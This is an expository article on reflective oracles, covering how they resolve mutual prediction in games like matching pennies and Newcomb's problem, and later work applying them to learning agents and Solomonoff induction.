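In matching pennies, suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails, but then the first would have foreseen that and played tails too. No pair of outputs is consistent. Neither program can simply run the other to see what it does, because the other would run it in turn, and so on without end.

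Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this problem with randomness. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Theirs answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it

- answers yes whenever the probability is greater than p
- answers no whenever the probability is less than p
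- may answer either way, possibly at random, when the probability equals p.

Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were smaller, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, which the oracle achieves by answering yes or no with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that handles all such questions at once.

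An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let W(a) be the outcome of action a, and let u be a utility between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. It is greater exactly when action 1 is better. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 0 be taking the five, with utility 0.5, and action 1 taking the ten, with utility 1. E outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the ten.

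In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players play heads, and let heads be action 1. The first player wants to match, and its program E outputs 1 with probability y. The second player's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above one half, the first player would always play heads, the second would always play tails, and y would be 0. Similar contradictions rule out everything except x = y = ½, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions reflectively, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

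Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has the function W, since the oracle doesn't provide it. They require only that W give the right outcome for the action the agent actually takes. For several players, they define W by replacing one player's action and leaving the other players' programs unchanged, which is a unilateral deviation. Two identical oracle agents therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas two FairBots would cooperate.

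In Newcomb's problem, their requirement doesn't determine whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. Suppose a predictor queries the oracle to find out what the agent will do. If W keeps the prediction fixed when the action changes, the agent two-boxes and gets 1. If W changes the prediction along with the action, the agent one-boxes and gets 1000. The requirement permits both versions of W because each gives the right outcome for the action taken.

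### Recent work with reflective oracles

Later work extends the oracle from single decisions to learning. A player who learns by updating beliefs can come to predict the others only if its initial beliefs give some probability to what they actually do, a condition economists call a grain of truth. This is hard to guarantee when everyone is learning, because each player's best strategy depends on beliefs about the others' best strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with the class of all strategies that a program can compute using a reflective oracle. The class contains every ordinary computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the class they face.

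Players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. When the game is unknown, they still converge if they occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while. Wyeth and colleagues also show that a suitable oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's answers, though one can't tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and Hutter see this as a main reason to consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents.

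*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, but its self-predicting agents can cooperate with their copies because they treat their own actions as evidence about what others will do. Their initial beliefs favour simple universes. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so the agents expect others to resemble them. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, such an agent expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The paper replaces Nash equilibrium with "embedded equilibrium", which accounts for similarities between agents. Both lines of work use an oracle to make mutual prediction consistent, but they reach different equilibria because they evaluate unchosen actions differently.

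In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies only prediction. Solomonoff induction forecasts a sequence of bits by combining a huge class of hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight. In the ordinary version, no program can compute the forecasts to a chosen accuracy, so a hypothesis that uses them may fall outside the class. With a reflective oracle, the class contains the optimal predictor and every hypothesis computable from its forecasts.

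This helps when a pattern covers only part of the data. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule. Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and uses the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. The class contains this hypothesis, so the predictor's total error can exceed the hypothesis's by only a bounded amount. Their forecasts for the odd bits are identical, so any difference in error comes from the even bits, and the predictor must learn the rule. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn it, although a normalised version succeeds.

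Kusum's predictor also gives every finite sequence a positive probability. If some of the bits record an agent's actions, the probability of an outcome given an unchosen action is always defined, rather than being zero divided by zero. But the bounds on the predictor's error apply only to the sequence that actually occurs, so if an agent always takes the five, they don't limit how wrong the forecasts about the ten may be.
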